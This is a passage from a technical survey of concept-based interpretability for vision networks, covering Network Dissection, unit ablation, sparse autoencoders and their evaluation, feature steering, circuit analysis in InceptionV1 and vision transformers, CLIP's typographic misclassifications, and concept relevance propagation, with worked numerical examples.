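Adding concepts to an incomplete list helps some methods more than others. When Kumar and Ahuja refitted the methods with increasing numbers of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved throughout, with smaller and smaller gains. The sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one measure. Kůr and colleagues, by contrast, fitted the concepts to pictures of all classes and kept the classifier's real weights. They found that the fidelity error fell with more concepts for every method they tried, including the factorisation behind ICE and CRAFT. Together, the results suggest that more concepts carry more of the information, but that methods lose much of it when they learn from one class at a time or report importances that aren't weights.

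Longer lists are harder to follow because people can keep only a few items in mind. Kumar and Ahuja propose choosing the number of concepts at which the errors level off, which is more principled than the fixed numbers used in earlier work, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. However, the number of concepts can be misleading because one MCD concept may span many dimensions. Five of them can hold far more information than five directions, and a label such as "tyres" may poorly summarise everything in the subspace.

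SURF's results all concern the last layer, where the head is a weighted sum. Kumar and Ahuja say the measure doesn't apply to earlier layers. But Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to return to earlier layers because distinct concepts tend to merge near the output. Even a perfect score would not show how the network detected the wheel.

### Concepts made of pixels

DictXAI avoids the choice of layer by defining its concepts in the picture itself. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, start with a dictionary of patterns d₁ to d_K, such as short pen strokes or edges at various angles, and write a picture x as

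x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K + d₀

The method chooses the amounts α to keep the remainder d₀ small while using few patterns. The right side equals x exactly, so substituting it for x doesn't change the network's output. Standard attribution methods can then divide the output among the patterns and the remainder, and the explanation covers the whole network instead of only its last layer. As with MCD, the sum is exact even when the dictionary is poor, so the remainder's share of the output still needs to be checked.

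Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits after stamping a mark on every 6 in the training set. They removed the patterns whose influence overlapped most with the mark and trained a new network on the cleaned pictures. On test pictures where the mark no longer indicated a 6, the new network came within 0.7 percentage points of one trained on unmarked digits, for all three kinds of mark. The procedure was given the mark's location, so the experiment shows that the patterns separate the mark cleanly from the digit, but not whether a user would have spotted the mark.

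Such a pattern is easier to name than a direction in the activations because anyone can look at it and see what it is. But the patterns are simple. A dictionary of 800 learned pen strokes describes handwritten digits well, but a wheel in a photograph can have any size, angle and colour, so no sum of a few fixed patterns corresponds to "wheel".

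## Scenes and aircraft: features read from single units and sparse dictionaries

Part of a trained network may respond to wheels of every size and colour, unlike a fixed pixel pattern. The simplest candidate for such a part is a unit, one of the channels in a convolutional layer, which produces one activation for each place in the picture. Researchers had already come across a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to find and name such units automatically.

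### Matching a unit to a word

The method relies on Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. For each unit, Bau and colleagues choose a threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5 percent of places across the collection. They enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and keep the region above the threshold. Then they compare this region with the one labelled, for example, "lamp", adding up pixels over all the relevant pictures:

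IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the unit highlights 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 800, and 300 are in both regions, the score is 300 / 1,500 = 0.2.

A unit counts as a lamp detector if its score exceeds 0.04, which is lenient. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels and lamps fill 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 is enough, so a unit could be labeled a lamp detector when 92 percent of the area it highlights shows something else. Some leniency is unavoidable because each unit highlights so little. For a concept that fills 5 percent of the pixels, a unit could never score much above 0.1, even if it responded to nothing else. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The threshold is therefore adequate for comparing networks, but judging whether a particular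 unit fits its label requires looking at its score.

People also judged the names, accepting 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of those written by other people in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the human-written names but 37 percent of the automatic ones, because Broden's colours and textures suited only a minority of the units there. These figures exclude units that people could not interpret, which made up about a quarter of the last layer.

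Individual units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match nameable concepts more often than arbitrary directions in the layer's activations do. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the layer's 256 activations, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, even though the rest of the network can undo the rotation, so its outputs need not change.

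*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, and that a match doesn't show that the unit plays the concept's role in the network's prediction. For example, a lamp detector might have no influence on whether the network classifies a scene as a bedroom.

### Removing the bed unit

Switching a unit off shows which classes depend on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the effect of switching off a unit selective for beds in a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Accuracy fell by 23 percent for youth hostels and 15 percent for bedrooms, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Even if both figures are percentage points, together they lower the average over 365 classes by only about 0.1 points, so overall accuracy alone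 would suggest that the unit didn't matter.

The experiment shows that the network uses the unit, which an overlap score can't show. It also gives the unit's name some support, since the damage occurred in scenes that contain beds. But removing a unit that responded to pillows or folded blankets would probably damage the same two classes.

If a concept is spread over several units, the network could still detect it after losing any one of them. *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to changing whole sets of units, both in classifiers and in networks that generate images.

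### More features than units

One unit can exceed the threshold for several concepts, but Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring name. A unit labeled "lamp" may therefore also respond to something unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves several units.

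Suppose a layer has two units to represent three aircraft parts. Landing gear produces the activations (5, 0), windows produce (0, 5), and the struts between a biplane's wings produce (3, 4). The first unit responds to landing gear and struts, and the second to windows and struts, so no single word describes well what either unit detects. Together, the units still identify the part if only one of the three is present. But if a patch shows faint landing gear (3, 0) and windows (0, 4), the activations add up to (3, 4), and the network can't distinguish them from struts. Superposition therefore works well only when features seldom occur together.

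### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three features from the two activations. Of the seven methods that Kumar and Ahuja compared on everyday objects, it had the lowest errors. Its encoder turns the activations x into amounts z of the features, from which its decoder computes the rebuilt activations x̂:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

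The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. For the aircraft example, this encoder works:

gear = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

windows = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)

struts = max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5)

The decoder multiplies each amount by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The directions are (1, 0) for gear, (0, 1) for windows and (0.6, 0.8) for struts:

| Patch shows | Activations | Gear | Windows | Struts | Rebuilt activations |
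|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing gear | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (5, 0) |
| Windows | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (0, 5) |
| Struts | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

Nobody supplies these weights or names. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the following sum small:

loss = average squared difference between x and x̂ + λ × average amount

The second term, the sparsity penalty, matters because 3 units of gear plus 4 of windows would also rebuild (3, 4) perfectly. With λ = 0.01, that description has a penalty of 0.01 × 7/3 = 0.023, compared with 0.01 × 5/3 = 0.017 for 5 units of struts, so training favours the description with one feature. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest amounts. Real dictionaries have thousands of features, and people name each one by looking at the patches that activate it most. Researchers usually train the autoencoder on a network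 that is already trained, though some networks have a dictionary built into their computation.

The preference for few features is an assumption about the network, and it can be wrong. If a patch contained faint landing gear and windows, this autoencoder would describe it as struts, with no reconstruction error.

### Blurring the landing gear

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy. The network's last stage represents an image as a 7 by 7 grid with 768 activations at each position. The autoencoder encodes each set of 768 activations as the strengths of 8,192 features, and its reconstructions account for 99.8 percent of the variance in the activations.

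For his experiments, Sharma chose eight features whose strongest patches looked like aircraft parts, including cockpits, windows and biplane struts. The names are approximate. A feature for rear landing gear sometimes responded to engines too, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s, so "underside of a 737" might be a better name.

Sharma then changed either the picture or the feature. In the picture, he blurred the patch where the feature was most active, or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and compared the effect with blurring a random place in the same picture. In the network, he set the feature's amount to zero and passed the rebuilt activations on to the final layers. These are the averages over the eight features:

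| Change | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 block around the feature's patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at all 49 places | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero at all 49 places | 0.00 | 0% |

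The features point to regions that affect the classifier's predictions. For flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, blurring the larger block changed 54 percent of predictions, compared with 6 percent for random blocks. For the 737's landing gear, the figures were only 4 and 2 percent. The comparison probably overstates the features' importance somewhat, because a random block may contain mostly sky. Blurring a different part of the aircraft would be a stricter control.

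Blurring a 3 by 3 block of patches, which can cover 18 percent of the picture, disturbs every feature in that area. Setting one feature to zero is a more specific test, and it never changed a prediction. Removing the 737 landing-gear feature everywhere lowered the correct logit by only 0.07. Removing random features had almost no effect, so the network does use the landing-gear feature, but the explanation "Boeing 737, because of the landing gear" would greatly exaggerate its importance.

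Sharma also removed a feature only at the location where it was strongest, which lowered the logit by 0.007. The effect is small largely because the network averages over all 49 locations before classifying the image, so each location contributes about 2 percent of the average.

Sharma concludes that single features do not decide the label on their own and that the network spreads its evidence over many features and places. The dictionary may also have split one concept among several features. If it has one feature for landing gear seen from the side and another for landing gear seen from below, removing either leaves the other in place, just as removing grey hair left wrinkles and glasses to support the label "old". Sharma proposes suppressing related features together, which would show whether landing gear matters more than any one of its features does.

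Eight features from one network can't show how sparse dictionaries behave in general. But Sharma picked features that looked meaningful, so they probably make the method look better than average features would.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

Reconstructing 99.8 percent of the variance does not establish that the features are the network's own, because an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and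 the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their other tests on language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. One version fixed the encoder's weights, and another fixed the decoder's directions. A third let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

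The third version did surprisingly well. A language model described each feature from examples, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. For one type of autoencoder, these predictions were 88 percent accurate with nearly random directions and 90 percent accurate with full training. Another test measured whether changing features could alter one fact about a subject without altering others. The score was 0.73 with nearly random directions and 0.72 with full training.

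The trained versions often did better than the random ones, so Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the two as matching. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, full training was significantly better 21 times at isolating a concept in a single feature and 20 times at editing facts. It gave better reconstructions every time. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell from 0.72 to about 0.55.

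A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still move well toward a true feature. For example, 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to it meets the limit exactly and has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in one of these models, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version can therefore learn a good deal about the real features. The experiment shows that good scores are possible with badly wrong directions, but it doesn't show that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

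None of these scores came from images. For vision, the paper compared trained dictionaries for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with dictionaries that had fully random weights. It selected rarely active features and examined images that activated them to different degrees. Some trained features at two of the layers had clearer meanings, but many at the other two were ambiguous, so trained features were not always clearly different from random ones. The paper gave no scores for this comparison, so the result is only a reason to run a proper test on vision models.

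### Checking the names against annotations

Later in the year, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used two collections of photographs that people had labeled, one with detailed attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the belly, and the other with everyday objects. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions.

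They first look for features that are active in the same pictures as an attribute. Suppose 50 pictures show a striped belly, and a feature is active in 40 pictures, 30 of which show one. The match is

F1 = 2 × 30 / (50 + 40) = 0.67

where 1 means perfect agreement. Because a dictionary may split one concept among several features, Klotz and colleagues can add a second and a third feature and count the attribute as detected if any of them is active. If a second feature picks up 10 of the missing striped bellies and nothing else, the match rises to 2 × 40 / (50 + 50) = 0.8. These combinations consistently matched better than single features, which supports the idea that concepts are split.

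A match may still come from things that accompany striped bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one attribute. An image editor replaced a bird's plain belly with a striped one, or removed the umbrella from a street scene. They checked the edits with an automatic classifier and by hand. This is the same strategy as removing smiles from faces, but here the test is whether the matching feature responds. Their score is

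(change in how often the added attribute's features are active) − (change for the removed attribute's features)

If the edit raises the share of pictures in which the "striped" features are active by 55 percentage points and lowers the share for the "plain" features by 40 points, the score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95. The maximum score is 2 when an edit replaces one attribute with another and 1 when it only removes an object.

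This score fell almost to zero for untrained dictionaries and for random activations, and the F1 match also dropped clearly. Three measures from earlier work were less reliable. One hardly distinguished trained features from random ones, another didn't distinguish them on the birds, and on the third an untrained dictionary scored higher than the trained ones. So training produces features in vision models that correspond to annotated concepts, even though some popular measures can't show it.

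Features in larger dictionaries were not always named more accurately. For one kind of autoencoder trained on the birds, the F1 match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, a search will find more that happen to occur with an attribute without responding to it. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Even the best matches scored well below simple detectors trained directly on the attributes, so much of the information about the birds in the activations isn't captured by any small group of features.

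Even a name that passes such tests can be vague about what the feature covers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) give the example of a CLIP feature labelled "dog", which may respond to the whole animal or mainly to the texture of its fur. To tell which, they crop a picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area the crops share. A feature that depends on local texture stays active in the same part of the picture, while one that depends on the wider context often moves, even though the shared pixels are identical.

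### Can a description predict the feature?

Annotations only help with concepts that someone has annotated. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model describe each feature, then tested how useful the description was. They divided each picture into 16 patches and had one model caption each patch. A second model, Gemma, used the captions from five pictures and the feature's activations to describe what the feature responds to. Gemma then used only that description and the captions from ten other pictures to predict how active the feature would be in each patch. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

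Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the autoencoders reconstructed 89 to 99 percent of the variance, but the average description scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the variance well without learning features that Gemma could describe.

A meaningful feature may still score low, because a caption may omit what the feature responds to, or a grid of 16 patches may cut an object into pieces that are hard to describe. Randomly shuffling the captions reduced the score for one setup to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information, but we can't tell how much they lose.

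Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to 16 people, for two features that responded to branches and water. Across 14 pictures, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The correlation is encouraging, but the estimate is far too imprecise to justify substituting Gemma for human judges. Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both features.

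Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the standard measures they compared were at best moderately correlated with one another or with the description scores, and they infer that no single measure is enough. Some of the disagreement may come from bad measures, though. One of the measures, which rates how similar the pictures that activate a feature are, barely distinguished trained from random features in Klotz and colleagues' test.

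### Naming a feature by turning it on

All these names are based on pictures that activate a feature, and such pictures usually have more than one thing in common. The pictures that most strongly activate a branch feature may all contain birds too, so the feature could be wrongly named "bird". Another approach is to activate the feature artificially and see what appears.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, did this in two models that answer questions about pictures, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave the model a plain white image and added a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations at every place:

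activations with feature = activations of the white image + α × feature direction

They then asked the model what the image showed. For one feature, the model wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" when given the pictures that activated the feature most strongly. When given the white image, it described thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

To compare descriptions, Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from them and measured how often these pictures activated the feature more strongly than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, descriptions from the white image succeeded 67.5 percent of the time, and those from the pictures that activated the feature most strongly, with the active areas highlighted, succeeded 79.1 percent of the time. Adding the feature's direction while the model processed those pictures gave the best result, 83.8 percent. Random directions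 did much worse than real features, so the white-image descriptions do depend on the feature.

The white image helped most with backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features where the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the feature's active areas. In 125 cases for Gemma 3, the strongest pictures produced a description of an animal, while the white image produced one of the background. Hiding the inactive parts of the pictures, and with them the distracting animal, instead of highlighting the active parts reduced this to 23 cases. Combining the highlighted pictures with the feature's direction reduced it only to 116.

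What activates a feature is also distinct from what its activation causes. The white-image test shows how activating the feature affects the later parts of the model. To say that the classifier detected branches, we also need to know that branches in a photograph activate the feature. The two kinds of evidence work best together, and descriptions based on the pictures that activate a feature most strongly tended to score better when they resembled those from the white image.

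Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the altered activations back into a picture, so that a person can see the change directly. They use a separate network that can draw a picture from a vision model's activations. If a feature has amount z and direction d at some place, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × d

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting γ to 2 doubles it. The edit adds only this change to the original activations, so it doesn't introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. For one bird feature, the strongest examples suggested pale tail feathers but also fitted a tail's position or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature represented the tail's colour.

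Gu and colleagues tested whether such redrawn pictures help GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, predict which of two new photographs activates a feature more. On one set of bird photographs, it was right 66.3 percent of the time after seeing the examples with the highest activation, 73.0 percent after also seeing examples with low activation, and 74.8 percent when the redrawn pictures were added. The redrawn pictures helped in seven of eight such tests, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points. Ordinary photographs with low activation helped more and are easier to obtain.

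The redrawn pictures are also somewhat unreliable. Changing the amount of a single patch feature moved the measured feature in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, and the drawing network may add details that usually accompany the change, as image editors can when they alter a face.

Control was much better for features of the vision model's summary of the whole picture, which contribute more directly to predictions. Gu and colleagues traced each summary feature back to the patch features that influenced it, and changed many of those together. The summary feature moved in the intended direction 87.0 percent of the time. It also changed more selectively when they combined at least several dozen patch features than when they used only a few. One summary feature drew on patch features for an object's presence, colour and shape, each active in different parts of the picture.

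## Cars and school buses: why a feature was detected

If a network labels a picture "school bus" because it detected wheels, we can also ask what in the picture made it detect wheels. Gu and colleagues went back one step by tracing features of a whole picture to features of its patches, but the patch features have causes too. To find them, researchers follow the network's computation back towards the pixels.

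### The car detector in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this by hand for parts of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). They studied circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, in the network's middle-to-late layers, a unit detects cars by combining the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The unit responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom.

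A convolutional unit can respond to such an arrangement because it has a separate weight for each position in a small grid, such as 5 by 5. A positive weight means that a part raises the unit's activation when it appears there, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. A simplified car detector with invented weights needs only a top and a bottom half:

| Part | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
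|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

The activation is the sum of the weights for the detected parts minus 3, or zero if the result is negative. A car with windows at the top and body and wheels at the bottom gives 2 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 2. If we turn the photograph upside down, the result is −1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −4, so the activation is zero. The list "windows, body, wheels" describes both photographs, so we need the weights to explain why the unit responds to only the first.

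The weights can also explain a mistake. A bicycle wheel below a shop window gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the unit weakly detects a car where there is none. There was no such explanation when the invented bird classifier detected a red head on a grey-headed pigeon.

In the real network, the next layer spreads the car information over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. Olah and colleagues regard this as superposition, which makes circuits much harder to read. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore puts understanding the units before understanding the weights that connect them. Explaining why a feature was detected depends on naming the earlier features correctly.

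### How far the evidence goes

If the "wheel" detector responded to any dark circle, the weights would be the same, but the explanation of how the network detects cars would be wrong. Olah and colleagues address this problem most thoroughly for curve detectors, a simpler feature in an early layer. Pictures optimised to activate these detectors contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. Artificial curves also activated them, but only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector's activation fell and the activation of the detector for the next angle rose.

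Their other three arguments come from the circuit. First, the weights form a recognisable method for finding curves. At each point along the curve, a smaller curve or line in a similar direction raises the unit's activation, and one in the opposite direction lowers it. Second, later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected. Third, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their theory, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes this reconstruction and compares the artificial and natural units over a range of curvatures and angles.

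The reconstruction is the best of these tests because a wrong theory would probably have failed it. But it shows only that the proposed method is enough to produce most of the behaviour. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand what many smaller weights do, and they can't rule out that something else occasionally activates the units.

The case for the car detector is weaker. It relies on the weights and on the names of the window, body and wheel detectors. The interpretation is plausible, and researchers can test it by setting the wheel weights to zero, which should change the unit's response in a predictable way. But this tests only one unit, and explaining why a whole network returned "sports car" would take many such results.

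In principle, one can repeat the procedure down to the first layer. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, most units there detect either a contrast between colours or a pattern of light and dark stripes at a particular angle. These units can be explained without further features, because their weights apply directly to the pixels.

### An apple with a note that reads "iPod"

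CLIP has features that respond to a thing in almost any form. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The unit seems to detect the idea of Spider-Man. But responding to words as well as images also means that CLIP can mistake a written word for the object it names. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

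They measured how often this works by printing a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. Without added words, the classifier built on CLIP was right 74.2 percent of the time.

| Printed text | Intended wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

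The text changed only about 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. The table shows that the apple was not an isolated case, but it doesn't show how often an arbitrary word would make CLIP misclassify an image, because Goh and colleagues chose texts they expected to work.

An explanation can mislead a user even when the feature it cites is named accurately. The name "iPod, the device" would be wrong for this feature. But suppose the researchers had named it "iPod, shown or written", and the classifier's output followed completely from it. The explanation "iPod, because the network detected an iPod feature" would still lead a user to look for a music player. To discover the mistake, she needs to know which pixels activated the feature.

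### Tracing a label through concepts to pixels

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, automate this step. Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network. At each unit j, it divides the relevance R among the inputs i in proportion to what each input contributed:

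R(i ← j) = (aᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is an input's activation and wᵢⱼ its weight. The shares add up to Rⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixels' relevances add up to the logit. Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter at a chosen layer. It keeps the relevance of one channel, such as "wheel", sets the others to zero, and continues towards the pixels.

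Suppose a car logit of 8 consists of 6 from a wheel channel and 2 from a window channel. The wheel's activation comes two thirds from the lower half of the picture and one third from the upper half, and the window's comes one quarter from the lower half and three quarters from the upper half:

| Part of the picture | Wheel | Window | Ordinary heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
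| Lower half | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The ordinary map shows only that both halves of the picture mattered. In the map for the wheel channel, a third of the evidence for a wheel comes from the part of the picture where there should be no wheels, which is suspicious.

Achtibat and colleagues identify what a channel represents by collecting the pictures in which it was most relevant to a prediction, instead of those that activated it most. In a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the most relevant channel responded to a dotted texture on the body. Other channels responded to red spots and black eyes on the head. The red-spot channel also responded to a strip of red in the tail, but a user who saw only the channel's name would probably have assumed the red was on the head.

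The method can also trace one channel to the channels below it. In a picture of a bee-eater, a feature the researchers call "animal on branch" drew mainly on features for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and on features for colourful feathers and threads. This circuit applies to a single picture, and another picture might activate the same feature through different lower features.

The researchers' most useful example is a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The relevance for "safe" was mostly on the watermark, where several channels responded to thin white strokes. When they switched off the 20 most relevant channels in that region one after another, the network's confidence changed but its answer was still "safe", so the watermark helped but wasn't decisive.

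They then looked for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant. They found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, some so faint that people could easily miss them. The same channel also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it would make the model worse at recognising classes that use it for good reasons. "Thin white strokes" is a better name for the channel than "watermark" because it fits both the safe and the puma, and the pixel map can show what the strokes are in each image.

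An experiment used two versions of a network, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture. Five groups of 25 people, recruited online, each saw one kind of explanation and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. The group shown Concept Relevance Propagation recognised 89.1 percent of the cases in which it had and 72.6 percent of those in which it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the best ordinary heat map, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent. Participants found the concept explanations the least clear of the five kinds, even though they were the most useful. Participants also knew in advance that they had to judge the border's effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have discovered it themselves.

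Relevance scores divide a number among inputs, and the shares can be extreme even when they add up exactly. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, so z = 0.1. If its relevance is 1, the formula assigns 50 to the first input and −49 to the second. These shares add up to 1, but they are too extreme to be useful in a heat map. Practitioners use modified rules to avoid such extremes, so the heat map depends partly on which rule they choose.

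### Reading circuits from a vision transformer

Olah and colleagues studied a convolutional network, in which a unit's inputs come from a small neighbourhood. Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and update a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. Attention steps move information between patches, and small networks called multilayer perceptrons process each patch separately. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for circuits in these models with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but imitates what the perceptrons compute instead of rebuilding their input:

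zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(k→l) zᵏ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

The perceptron in layer l receives xˡ, and ŷˡ approximates its output. The rule φ leaves only a few features active. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the current and later layers. The influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is then a dot product:

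w(s → t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers up to t) · (encoder vector of t)

If the decoder vectors add up to (3, 1) and the encoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), the weight is 2. Some pairs of features have large weights even though they are rarely active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. A weight of 2 becomes 0.4 if the features are active together 20 percent of the time, while a weight of 6 becomes 0.06 if they are active together 1 percent of the time.

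They call the result a global circuit, because it doesn't depend on any one picture. To test it, they took 50 classes from ImageNet and replaced the ten features with the largest weights in each class's circuit with their average activations. These are the mean accuracies for CLIP, for DINO, which learned without labels, and for a transformer trained on labels:

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
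|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Largest adjusted weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Largest unadjusted weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The adjusted weights are better than the weights or the frequencies alone at identifying features that the models use. The evidence is strong for CLIP and modest for DINO. Replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little here.

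For a single picture, the researchers multiply a feature's activation by the rate at which it changes a later feature, and keep only the most influential connections. In CLIP's circuit for a photograph of a school bus, early features for blue and for grids lead to wheels and windows, then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The test of such a circuit is

faithfulness = (logit with the circuit only − logit with no features) / (logit with all features − logit with no features)

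where "no features" means that every feature has its average activation. If the three logits are 8 for the circuit, 2 for no features and 10 for all features, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. A second score applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. If that part alone gives a logit of 4, the score is 0.25, and a low value means that the circuit contains most of what the prediction needs. Chen and colleagues call this second score completeness. For CLIP, circuits from transcoders beat those from sparse autoencoders by 24.4 percent on the first score and 22.1 percent on the second, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

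Chen and colleagues also used the circuits to correct a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that relied on the background. Features that appeared in the circuit for water backgrounds or the circuit for land backgrounds, but not both, were presumably background cues. Replacing these features with their averages raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48 to 71 percent and lowered it for landbirds on land from 98 to 95 percent. Replacing the same number of features, chosen at random from the most active ones, lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22 percent. They report only these two groups, so it is unclear whether accuracy also improved for landbirds on water.

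These circuits come from the weights of the transcoder, which only approximates the transformer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits capture attention only indirectly. If attention copies evidence of a wheel from one patch to another, the circuit may show that the wheel mattered without showing how the evidence reached the second patch.

### FaCT: a network whose contributions add up

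*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximation by changing the network. The goal is for every logit to be an exact sum of concept contributions, and for every concept's activation to be an exact sum of pixel contributions. Ordinary networks prevent this because each layer adds constants that belong to no input, and because the features don't fully reconstruct the activations.

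To remove the constants, FaCT uses B-cos layers. A unit in such a layer has a weight vector ŵ of length 1 and computes

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

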